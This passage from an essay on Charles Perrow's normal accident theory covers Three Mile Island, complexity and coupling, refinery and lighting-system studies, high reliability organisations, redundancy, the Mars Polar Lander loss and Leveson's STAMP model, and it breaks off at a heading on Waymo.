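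The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week after the accident, listed six human, design and mechanical failures rather than four. The closed valves on the emergency lines mattered mainly because they distracted the operators while the leak was getting worse. They did little physical harm, since an operator found and opened them after eight minutes, long before the core was in danger.

### Whose mistake it was

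The president's commission concluded that inappropriate action by the operators was the major cause. Consultants to the NRC disagreed and blamed the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow called most operator errors in such accidents "retrospective", because they only count as errors once investigators know the outcome. When operators break a rule and it works, nobody investigates, so they get no credit. In this case, the operators had followed their training.

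Others knew of this danger before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The plant was running at only 9% power, and they found the fault before any damage occurred. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its other customers. The memo was still circulating within the company when the Three Mile Island reactor melted down. Separately, an engineer at another utility had written a description of almost the same sequence of events and sent it to the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox.

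This is awkward for Perrow, who described normal accidents as unanticipated and impossible to prevent. He answered that warnings stand out only in hindsight. Nuclear plants sent the NRC about 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and nobody could have treated them all as urgent. That explains why the right people did not act, but it doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen the accident. Perrow also pointed out that the industry as a whole was loosely coupled, with separate plants, manufacturers and laboratories. This kept trouble at one plant from disturbing the others, but it also weakened the warnings.

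### What makes a system complex

Perrow contrasts complex interactions with linear ones, in which parts affect each other in the expected order of production. His encyclopedia article lists eight differences between the two.

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts sit close together | Parts are spread out |
| Several parts depend on one shared connection | Each part has its own connection |
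| Subsystems connect with one another | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes are available | Substitution is easy |
| Many feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Controls affect several things and each other | Each control has a single purpose |
| Operators rely on indirect information | Operators get direct information |
| People understand the process only partly | People understand the process well |

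A shared connection can lead to a common-cause failure, in which several parts, including backups, fail for one reason. Three Mile Island also illustrates feedback and indirect information, because the loss of water raised the reading that operators used to judge how much water was in the reactor's cooling system.

Parts of a system can interact simply because they are close together. Perrow describes a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, that grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi. The wreck cut open an oil tank where it met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine. The crew then sprayed the fire with water, which spread the oil.

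An interaction can be unplanned without being complex in this sense. If a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, the operator can see what will happen next. A complicated product doesn't make a system complex either. Perrow considered the production of fighter planes linear, and universities complex. He stressed that linear interactions far outnumber complex ones in every system, even a nuclear plant, so complexity is a matter of degree.

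### What makes a system tightly coupled

Perrow's list for coupling is about how much room there is to recover.

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps come in a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method works | Other methods are available |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment and people | Some slack in all of these |
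| Designers must provide buffers and backups in advance | People can often find them on the spot |
| Substitutes are few and planned | Substitutes often turn up by chance |

The last two rows concern improvisation, which is rarely possible in a tightly coupled system. The staff at Three Mile Island did improvise, however, using two pumps not designed for the purpose to keep water moving through the damaged core. One pump soon failed, but the other ran for days.

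Tight coupling often saves money. Babcock & Wilcox's steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 minutes for one rival design and 30 for another. The company's design had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped. After the Three Mile Island accident, the company gave up that advantage and had the reactor shut down whenever the turbine did.

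### The chart

Because the two properties can vary separately, Perrow drew a chart with four quarters. These are some of the systems he placed in each.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, mining, research firms |

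A dam is tightly coupled because once a part gives way, nobody can isolate the failure or hold back the water. But engineers can still understand what is happening. Perrow calls this kind of failure a component failure accident, in which one part fails and the consequences follow a predictable path.

An assembly line is linear too, so a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end. The line can also stop while someone fixes the fault.

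In a university, by contrast, teaching, research and administration affect one another in ways that nobody plans, and people there even value the surprises. These interactions do little harm because someone else can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant also has unplanned interactions, but like a dam, it leaves people little time to respond. Perrow expected system accidents to be unavoidable only in nuclear plants and similar systems.

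A system's position on Perrow's chart depends on how much of the system is considered. The shifts on a Durham longwall were tightly coupled, but Perrow classed mining as a whole as loosely coupled because miners can usually close off the affected area and keep working elsewhere. He placed industries by judgement rather than measurement, which leaves open how well the chart predicts accidents and where AI systems would go on it.

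### Counting the combinations

Perrow wrote that the possible combinations of failures grow "geometrically" with the size and complexity of a plant, but he did not work through the arithmetic. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each part of a plant is faulty 1% of the time and faults occur independently. A plant with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 possible groups of three.

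| Parts | Pairs | Groups of three | Share of the time that two or more parts are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | Over 99.9% |

Ten times as many parts means at least a hundred times as many pairs and a thousand times as many groups of three. The total number of combinations of all sizes roughly doubles with each part added, so it grows geometrically in the strict sense. An engineer who spent one minute on each pair in the largest plant would need almost a year without sleep, and the groups of three would take more than 300 years. The plant would also nearly always have several faults at once. This is realistic enough, since Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves and its staff expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times, for no good reason.

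Most of these possible interactions never matter. If 100 parts stand in a line and each affects only the next, engineers have just 99 links to check, so size alone is a poor guide to complexity. Designers can also reduce the number of possible interactions by dividing the 100 parts into ten sealed modules of ten, so that parts interact freely only within their own module. There are then 450 pairs of parts inside the modules and 45 pairs of modules, or 495 in all instead of 4,950. *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) recommends modules for this reason, and because they stop a failure in one from spreading to the rest.

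### Racing a failure

Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents* points out that two interacting failures do not cause a normal accident if there is time to sort them out. People can stop a disturbance if they notice it, diagnose it and act before it spreads. They have less time to do this in a tightly coupled system, and they need more time if the system is also complex, because diagnosis takes longer.

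Suppose, again with invented figures, that operators need two minutes to notice a problem and five to act on it. Diagnosing it takes three minutes in a linear plant, for a total of 10, and 40 minutes in a complex plant, for a total of 47.

| | Failure spreads in 60 minutes | In 20 minutes | In 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear plant (10 minutes needed) | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Complex plant (47 minutes needed) | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

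The middle column shows the case Perrow had in mind, in which tight coupling is disastrous only when the system is also complex. The right-hand column covers the dam, where everyone understands the failure but understanding it makes no difference.

Real accidents don't always fit this account neatly. At Three Mile Island, tight coupling made the first few minutes more confusing, but most of the harm came from the 142 minutes the operators took to diagnose the leak that ruined the core. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes, and the operators took eight to find the closed valves. In rival designs, where the generators boiled dry more slowly, they would have found the valves in time. But they had nearly two hours before the leak caused the first signs of fuel damage, and they could have stopped it in moments by closing the backup valve.

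If that is right, slowing a process down will not help much unless the people in charge can also find out what is wrong. A gauge for the water level over the core might have helped these operators more than another hour would have. But Perrow reports that an official of the manufacturer was reluctant to encourage such a gauge because it would make other problems worse.

### Who should be in charge

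A tightly coupled system needs central control because failures spread too fast for discussion, the steps have to happen in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the whole system. An operator who improvises may upset another part of the plant. But a complex system needs local control, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults, and they have to be free to depart from the manual.

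A dam can be run with central control and a university with local control, but a nuclear plant needs both at once. Perrow concluded that combining them is difficult and perhaps impossible. Designers and managers tend to prefer central control, and he found that risky systems were usually too centralised as a result. He also worried that the pursuit of safety would lead to authoritarian organisations.

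The emergency water at Three Mile Island shows how hard it is to get the balance right. A strict order to keep the pumps running would have saved the core, and Babcock & Wilcox sent out new instructions saying so after the accident. Several months later, staff at another plant followed them with dangerous results, and the instructions were changed back to something closer to the old ones. The right action depended on the kind of leak, and the operators had to decide before they could know which kind they had.

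Proponents of high reliability theory, a rival school, put more faith in training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. Perrow found operators at chemical plants who loosened the coupling themselves. They overrode the automatic system and shut down the affected parts by hand, cutting them off from the rest of the plant. This suggests a partial solution, though it only works if parts of the plant can run separately.

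### Why more safeguards may not help

Perrow thought that the usual response to an accident, adding alarms and backups, could make matters worse, because every safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. He cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who argued that the backups engineers added to guard against common-cause failures made the plant more complex and so caused more of these failures.

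In one example, messages used to check the US missile warning system caused a false alarm. Headquarters continually sent them to the command posts to confirm that the line was working. They had the same format as a real warning, with the number of missiles set to zero. When a 46-cent computer chip failed, some of the zeros became twos, and bomber crews started their engines. Staff recognised the false alarm within three minutes because neither the satellites nor the radar had detected a launch. Backups can evidently still help when, like these sensors, they don't share the fault.

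Perrow preferred to simplify systems or loosen their coupling. Air traffic controllers did this when new technology let them keep planes further apart and in narrow lanes, and engineers did it by replacing piston engines with jets, which are less complex. He wrote that nuclear plants need not store spent fuel in pools above the reactor, where a power failure could set it off. Such changes often have drawbacks. Canada's reactors, for example, were reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, but also far less efficient.

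### What "normal" means

Perrow used "normal" to mean that an accident is an inherent property of a system, not that it happens often. "It is normal for us to die," he wrote, "but we only do it once." System accidents are rare even in the systems most prone to them. Component failure accidents are far more common, and Perrow thought people could prevent them.

An accident can therefore be inevitable and still be very unlikely in any one lifetime. Suppose a country runs 100 reactors for ten years. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of a meltdown every year, the chance of at least one meltdown is about 63%. If the yearly chance is one in 100,000, it is about 1%. A meltdown is certain in both cases if the reactors run for long enough, but a government might reasonably accept the second risk and refuse the first. Perrow's theory explains why the chance never falls to zero, but not how large it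 is.

Perrow wanted to abandon both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, according to a 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*. He thought other systems could continue if people redesigned them or reduced the harm they could do. For a third group, Collins explains in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, society should keep reducing the risk and accept that some accidents will happen.

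Perrow based this ranking on complexity and coupling, but also on how many people an accident could kill, whether they would be workers, passengers, bystanders or future generations, and what the alternatives were. Someone could accept his whole account of Three Mile Island and still want to keep nuclear power, for example because burning coal kills people every year without any accident. The reviewer in the *Columbia Journal* found his treatment of the economic consequences vague and said he had neglected ordinary pollution.

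Perrow later became more hopeful about large networks. Many people had feared that computers would fail together when the year 2000 arrived, but the many failures that occurred stayed isolated. Perrow credited the repairs made beforehand, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. A single plant might be tightly coupled inside but only loosely linked to everything else.

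### Which disasters count

Perrow says in *Accidents, Normal* that the chemical leak at Bhopal, the Chernobyl meltdown and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were not truly system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes and could clearly have avoided the disasters. He later said the same of the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima, where the company admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In his view, complexity and coupling had "aided" such disasters but had not caused them. Readers nonetheless often take the famous disasters of the 1980s as proof of his theory, and *MIT Technology Review* (2000) wrote that Bhopal, Chernobyl and *Challenger* had borne out his warnings perfectly.

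The theory therefore applies more narrowly than its reputation suggests. Bhopal killed at least 4,000 people by Perrow's figures, while Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on anyone's health. Perrow also concluded from Bhopal that even a serious failure seldom becomes a catastrophe. After that leak and a smaller one in West Virginia, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal. None killed as many people, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest houses happened to be favourable.

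It can also be hard to tell which kind of accident has occurred. In 2012, Perrow defined a normal accident as one caused by unexpected interactions even though everyone tried very hard to be safe. But he had written in *Accidents, Normal* that people at every level of the company running Three Mile Island did not seem to have tried very hard. He thought an accident would eventually have happened there even if they had. That may be true, but the accident that did happen is still a doubtful example of his theory.

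## Whether coupling and complexity predict accidents

Perrow worried that his chart might be circular. In a footnote to *Normal Accidents*, he admitted that he may have judged an industry's complexity and coupling partly from a rough idea of how often it had system accidents. For example, if air traffic control had few of them, he might have assumed it was neither very complex nor tightly coupled, and then looked for evidence of that. A chart drawn this way would fit the accident record even if the theory were false. Perrow thought a real test would need stricter definitions and systems he had not already studied.

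Frederick Wolf tested normal accident theory and wrote in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) that there had been very few tests since Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* came out in 1984.

### Refineries

Wolf's doctoral research compared 36 American oil refineries over the period 1992 to 1997, which avoids the problem of comparing whole industries. Sammarco (2003), in *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems*, describes how Wolf measured complexity. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processes joined by pipes. At the points where these connect, called nodes, staff monitor and control variables such as flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf multiplied the numbers of states that each of these variables could take to get his index of complexity, which is the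 number of states the whole refinery could be in.

Suppose a small refinery has four nodes with three readings each, and every reading can be low, normal or high. The 12 readings give 3¹², or 531,441, possible states. A fifth node would multiply that by 27, to about 14 million.

Wolf classed continuous processes as tightly coupled, because their steps run in a fixed order with little slack, and wholly or partly batch processes as more loosely coupled. The complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions, as Perrow's theory predicts. Perrow praised a related paper by Wolf and Eli Berniker for measuring complexity and coupling effectively.

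However, the index rises steeply with size and does not measure whether the readings affect one another. Twelve separate tanks with one gauge each would score the same as 12 gauges on one loop of pipe, although only the loop is complex in Perrow's sense. A refinery with twice as many pipes should also have about twice as many leaks, even if no two faults interact. The result therefore supports Perrow only if accidents rise faster than the number of parts. Releases and fires are also a broader category than system accidents, since a single corroded pipe can cause either.

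*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. It found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. Wolf suggested that managers' budgets, and not only the manufacturing process, can create tight coupling.

*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, a companion study of the 70 refineries, found the same relationship after allowing for complexity and coupling. This counts slightly against Wolf's suggestion that a shortage of money does harm by tightening the coupling, because allowing for coupling should then have removed much of the relationship. But a measure of coupling based on the type of process would miss the kinds of slack that money buys, such as spare staff and time for maintenance.

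Resources were also related to workers' rate of injury and illness. Capital spending on health, safety and the environment had no significant relationship with either outcome. Refineries may spend most on safety after something has gone wrong, which would hide any benefit of the spending.

### A simulated lighting system

John Sammarco, an engineer at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, wanted measures of complexity that would work for computer systems as well as refineries. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), he drew a system's requirements as a graph, with arrows showing which parts depend on which, and tried 15 measures on it.

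A small invented graph is enough to explain two of them. In the simplest arrangement, a motion sensor, a timer, a controller and a lamp form a chain in which each part affects only the next. In a second arrangement, the sensor also affects the controller and the lamp directly, and the timer also affects the lamp directly.

| | Chain | With the extra connections |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 4 | 4 |
| Arrows | 3 | 6 |
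| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 4 |
| Out-degree of the sensor | 1 | 3 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent routes through the graph. For a graph like this one, it equals the number of arrows minus the number of parts, plus two. A part's out-degree is the number of arrows that leave it. A high out-degree suggests what Perrow called a shared connection, because a faulty sensor now disturbs three parts directly.

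Sammarco had 32 volunteers operate a simulated system that adjusted office lights to the daylight and to whether anyone was there. Each carried out three sets of tasks on a more complex version and a simpler one. They rated from 1 to 5 how predictable, observable and usable the system was, and Sammarco combined their ratings with notes from observers who did not know the purpose of the research. He dropped the data from four people who gave consistently high ratings while the observers' notes suggested much lower ones.

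The simpler version did better on all three counts, most of all on predictability, where its median scores ranged from 4.4 to just under 5, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 for the complex version. Five of the 15 measures, including forms of both described above, tracked the ratings closely enough to pass Sammarco's threshold, with the ratings falling as the measures rose.

Sammarco's experiment supports one step in Perrow's argument, that people find densely connected systems harder to predict. It did not test accident rates, because the outcome it recorded was people's opinions. All the measures concerned complexity, so the experiment could not show what happens when a system also leaves people little time. Sammarco also points out that he studied only one system, that most of his volunteers were technical staff, and that the measures alone cannot predict outcomes.

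Even a good measure taken in quiet conditions could mislead if complexity and coupling change during an emergency. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review by a Norwegian research institute, gives the example of a blow-out on the Snorre A oil platform. The planners did not think the work on the well was particularly complex. Once gas began leaking up through the sea, the crew needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a ship bringing it might have ignited the gas. They also needed main power to pump the mud, and it was off for the same reason. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, made a similar point about the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, where crowding, poor visibility and garbled messages tightened the coupling as the day went on.

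### Accident rates that do not fit the chart

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), by Nancy Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, compares Perrow's chart of industries by complexity and coupling with the accident record. Leveson is a safety engineer at MIT who has her own model of accidents. They note that Perrow classed aircraft and nuclear weapons as complex and tightly coupled, yet commercial aircraft have very few accidents, and no accident has ever set off a nuclear explosion. Mining is lower on the chart but has always been dangerous.

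They also count refineries and chemical plants as dangerous examples of manufacturing, which Perrow placed in the lowest quarter. That is unfair to him, because his chart lists chemical plants separately, among the complex and tightly coupled systems. His answer on mining was that he was predicting system accidents rather than accidents in general, and he thought most mining accidents were component failures.

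The definitions of coupling and complexity are harder to defend. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in 1999 of "ill-defined concepts" and a lack of criteria for measuring either property. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* groups mining with linear systems in the text but puts it on the complex side of the chart. Engineers distinguish several kinds of coupling. Two computers that share a database, for instance, are coupled through data even if neither has to act quickly. Leveson and colleagues add that coupling produces much of a system's complexity, so the two properties are less independent than the chart implies.

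The chart also gives each industry a single point, although designs within an industry can differ greatly. All nuclear plants share one entry, but the reactor at Three Mile Island gave its operators far less time to respond than rival designs would have. Perrow classed space missions as tightly coupled, whereas Leveson and colleagues say that spacecraft designs are very conservative and loosely coupled. They would classify each system by its own design, which would also deal with the circularity if the assessors did not know the design's accident record.

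Their other main objection is that the chart leaves out the hazard. Risk combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be, and complexity and coupling affect only the likelihood. Perrow attributed the safety of bakeries to their linear interactions, but a teddy bear factory could not poison a town even if its production line were highly complex. Perrow did, however, consider how many people an accident could kill when he recommended which technologies to abandon.

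Hopkins also argued that most major accidents have more ordinary causes. He studied the 1998 explosion at the Longford gas plant in Australia. *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), an essay on the accident, reports that the company had formally reviewed what might go wrong in some parts of the operation but not in others. This kind of omission can cause a disaster in a simple plant too.

### Whether any evidence could refute the theory

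In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude that it does not appear to be, for two reasons. However long a system has run safely, a normal accident could still happen tomorrow. And whether an accident counts as normal depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. They would still teach the theory to people who design and run technology, because even if it is a truism, society does not act on it.

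The first problem is less serious if someone adds a probability to the theory. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion were 5% a year, the chance of 60 years without one would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, so the actual record would be strong evidence against that figure. If the chance were 1% a year, the chance of 60 safe years would be about 55%. The record is therefore evidence against a high risk, though it is consistent with one that most people would still find alarming. But Perrow gave no such figure, and no safe record can count against the bare claim that an accident is inevitable.

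Solving the second problem requires a rule, agreed in advance, for deciding which failures belong to the system and which interactions count as unexpected. Wolf avoided this problem in his study of refineries by counting releases of hazardous material, which can be identified wherever the analyst draws the system's boundary. But his method cannot distinguish normal accidents from others.

### Organisations that rarely fail

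*Organizing for Reliability* recounts that Perrow's rivals in the high reliability school deliberately began with organisations that handled great hazards and had not failed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied American aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among other cases. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported that a carrier would typically handle over 10,000 landings in six months without an accident. Crews made more than 600 aircraft movements a day on a crowded deck, and two aircraft touched only about once in 7,000 moves, or roughly every 12 days.

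The researchers explained this mainly by how people worked together. Crew members had overlapping jobs and could see one another, so someone usually noticed a mistake in time to correct it. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but when the deck got busy, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. In air traffic control centres, colleagues would join a controller who had too much to watch. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described habits they thought such organisations shared, including worrying about small failures and deferring to expertise over rank.

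If this is right, Perrow was too pessimistic about combining central and local control, because an organisation can switch between them as conditions change. But on a carrier, unlike in many systems, a sailor who aborts a landing puts the aircraft into a safe state, since there is usually little else in the sky. Leveson and colleagues describe recent near misses at busy airports in which pilots abandoned a landing and came too close to planes taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots were right to abandon the landing but could not see the whole system, so safety depended on procedures and runway layouts that someone had to plan in advance.

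The choice of cases is another weakness. Researchers who study only organisations with good records cannot tell whether those with bad records have the same habits. La Porte and Consolini also described people who knew almost everything technical about their work, in organisations whose technology had changed little. The researchers visited aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a carrier could cancel flights in bad weather without much loss. A company selling a new product in a competitive market lacks both that knowledge and the freedom to wait.

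The definition of high reliability is also easy to meet. Roberts proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if there were tens of thousands of times when it could have had a catastrophe and did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that a dangerous activity could fail at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation could have one catastrophe every day and still qualify. They would instead compare accident rates for similar activities over the same period, and they say that carrier landings are fairly dangerous by that measure.

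They also argue that the carriers and air traffic control don't contradict Perrow, because neither was tightly coupled or interactively complex. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and a flight into phases, and limits what passes between them. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before two planes collide. The system is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, as Perrow recommended.

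This reply could also become circular, if every system that proved safe were then judged to be loosely coupled. It works for air traffic control because anyone can check the sectors and distances without knowing how many planes have crashed. The slack also has a drawback. Leveson and colleagues say that air traffic control changed little in 30 years, because nobody managed to introduce new technology safely, and that air traffic was heading for gridlock.

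Berniker, who had worked with Wolf on the refineries, belonged to the sociotechnical tradition that began in the coal mines. Berniker (2012), in *Complex Systems Failure*, praised Weick and Sutcliffe but complained that they wrote as if an organisation could acquire these habits whatever its structure. He thought the habits required self-managing groups like those the Tavistock researchers had studied. He proposed teams of operators, maintenance staff and outside experts who would investigate every unexplained change in a plant and take charge in a serious emergency. The teams would have no authority over staff at other times, because people hide mistakes from anyone who can punish them. He expected legal liability to make this proposal hard to carry out.

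### Near misses with nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both schools against the safety record of American nuclear weapons, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He considered this a tough test for Perrow's theory and did not expect the theory to do well, but he concluded that the accidents and near misses he found strongly supported it.

Sagan's strongest evidence against the high reliability school is his finding that the organisations in charge of nuclear weapons often did not learn from their mistakes, or drew lessons that made things worse. They had their own interests to protect, and the pressure to keep operating sometimes outweighed safety. An organisation's records show these failures to learn more clearly than they show how close it came to disaster.

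Leveson and colleagues note that near misses can support either side, because one reader sees a lucky system and another sees defences that held. Asking what stopped each event helps to tell the two apart. When a faulty chip produced a false missile warning, satellites and radar exposed it, so the defences worked as intended. *Accidents, Normal* describes a cloud of explosive vapour that drifted over a suburb in Florida and did not ignite because it was night and there were no cars to provide a spark. Nobody had designed that protection or could count on it the next time.

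Some accidents fit neither school well. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, describes how a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in 1991. The battery's software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that anyone would leave the system running for so long. This was not a normal accident, because the cause was well understood. The article argues that a better culture in the Army would not have prevented it either, because the problem was too little contact between Army users and the contractor's programmers.

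More broadly, the article criticises both schools for studying what organisations do once a system is in service, although the most important decisions come earlier. It cites one study of military aviation mishaps that attributed 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions to the initial concept stage. Researchers have since applied both theories to military AI, where much the same gap between users and developers could arise.

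### What a backup is worth

The two schools also disagreed about redundancy. The high reliability researchers admired redundancy such as that on an aircraft carrier, where at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing plane. Perrow and Sagan thought backups often make a system more dangerous.

How much backups reduce risk depends heavily on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose a plant has two guards against an explosion, and each fails once in every 100 emergencies. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 emergencies (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that a tenth of each guard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. That shared cause disables both guards once in 1,000 emergencies (0.1 × 0.01). Adding the cases where both fail for separate reasons (0.009 × 0.009) brings the total to about one in 925.

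| Chance that all guards fail in an emergency | Two guards | Three guards |
|---|---|---|
| No failures share a cause | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% of failures share a cause | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% of failures share a cause | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |

In the bottom row, a third guard makes the plant almost no safer. An engineer who assumed the guards fail independently would expect it to make the plant 100 times safer. Giving the two existing guards separate power supplies would improve safety far more than adding a third.

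In this example, the second guard still makes the plant about nine times safer than one guard would. If the plant has one emergency a year, the second guard prevents an explosion about once in 112 years, so it would do more harm than good only if it caused explosions more often than that. Safety features can cause accidents, as happened in 1966, when a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra precaution broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Backups can also encourage people to take more risks, as when NASA relied on a second seal in deciding to launch *Challenger*.

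Leveson and colleagues think the two schools were arguing about different systems. A second person on a carrier's deck protects against random slips, because two people seldom make the same slip at the same moment. But a second computer running the same program doesn't protect against a mistake in the program, because the mistake will affect both computers. People can share causes of failure too, if they had the same faulty training or if each assumes the other has checked.

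The same engineers regard redundancy as one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They would rather use a less dangerous material, simplify the design, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong one. Perrow also recommended simpler and more loosely coupled designs, so Dulac and colleagues are wrong to say that he considered no remedy except redundancy. He wrote that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled had found ways to become less so. The engineers' better argument is that people can limit the harm from accidents they cannot foresee, as shipbuilders do when they provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

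## Safety as an emergent property, and how hazards are analysed

Engineers who call safety an emergent property mean only that it depends on how the parts of a system fit together. People can explain, calculate and design for this dependence, although the word "emergent" can make safety sound unpredictable.

Stopping distance is a simple case. It is the distance a car travels before it reacts to an obstacle, which is its speed times its reaction time, plus the distance it travels while braking, which is its speed squared divided by twice its rate of braking. Suppose a driverless car reacts in half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second.

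| Speed | Stopping distance | If the car recognises traffic cones from 60 metres | From 100 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 mph | about 25 metres | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 65 mph | about 75 metres | Hits the cones | Stops in time |

Cameras with a range of 60 metres are good enough for a car travelling at 35 mph but not at 65 mph. An engineer could not tell whether the car was safe from the range of its cameras or the strength of its brakes alone, but could work it out quickly from both figures and the speed.

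Language-model researchers use "emergent abilities" in a different sense, for skills that large models have but smaller ones lack, and that were hard to predict from the smaller models. The term describes how one component changes as developers enlarge it, whereas safety depends on relations between components, even when all of them are old and well understood, as brakes are.

### The Mars Polar Lander

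NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as it came in to land. In the 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson gives the loss as an example of a system accident in which every component met its specified requirements.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so NASA's investigators could only work out the most probable cause. The legs had sensors to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the engines. When the legs unfolded, high above the ground, the jolt could make the sensors briefly signal a landing, and the software stored that signal. About 40 metres up, the software began checking for touchdown, found the stored signal and stopped the engines.

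The lander's legs unfolded as planned, the sensors reacted to the movement, and the software responded to the touchdown signal as specified. But the specification did not require the software to ignore signals from the unfolding legs. Leveson attributes such losses to errors in dividing a system's functions among its components.

One could fairly call the software a faulty part, because its specification was wrong. But only someone who knew how the legs behaved could have spotted the fault, since the software would have passed any test against its own specification.

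The same imperfect sensors would not have caused this problem if the lander's software had discarded any earlier signals before it began its final check. Duplicate sensors might not have helped, because they could have reacted to the same jolt. Leveson also describes flight tests of an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control system to guard against software errors. Every software problem the tests found was in the code that managed the two versions, while the simpler control software worked perfectly.

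### One crash, seven explanations

Investigators usually describe an accident as a chain of events and look for the link that broke. Leveson thinks this leaves too much to the investigator's choice, and illustrates the problem with an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed R into the flight computer. The chart identified Rozo as R, but the computer used R for another beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, so the plane turned towards the mountains.

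Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson lists seven explanations that would connect them:

- The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The crew changed course without checking where it would take them.
- The chart and the computer used different codes for the same beacon.
- The computer did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest.
- The airline had not taught its pilots about duplicate codes.
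- The company that supplied the charts had not told airlines about the differences.
- No worldwide standard covered such databases.

An investigator can find somebody to blame in the first item on the list, but needs all seven to prevent the next crash, because better discipline in one cockpit would leave the same hazards in place for every other crew. However, a complete list does not show an airline with a limited budget which item to fix first.

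### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as keeping a system within limits, called safety constraints. An accident happens when the people and machines that should enforce those limits fail to.

A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It issues commands, called control actions, and receives feedback on their results. It also needs a picture of the state of whatever it controls, which STAMP calls its process model. In a person this is a belief, while in a program it may be a single stored value. Finally, the controller needs a control algorithm, which is its way of choosing commands based on that model.

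At Three Mile Island, for example, the constraint was that water must cover the core. The operators' feedback included a misleading water level in the pressurizer, which gave them a wrong process model. The Polar Lander's software also had a wrong process model, a stored value that meant "landed".

Most controllers have controllers of their own. Managers supervise operators, regulators supervise companies, and each level needs feedback from the one below. Together these levels make up the control structure. A regulator, like an operator, can have a wrong process model, for example if it believes a company has fixed a fault that is still there.

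STAMP is partly a definition. If every accident counts as inadequate control, no accident could show that the theory is wrong. Critics made much the same complaint about Perrow's theory. A fairer test of STAMP is whether it helps analysts find hazards they would otherwise have missed.

### Waymo's cars on closed freeways

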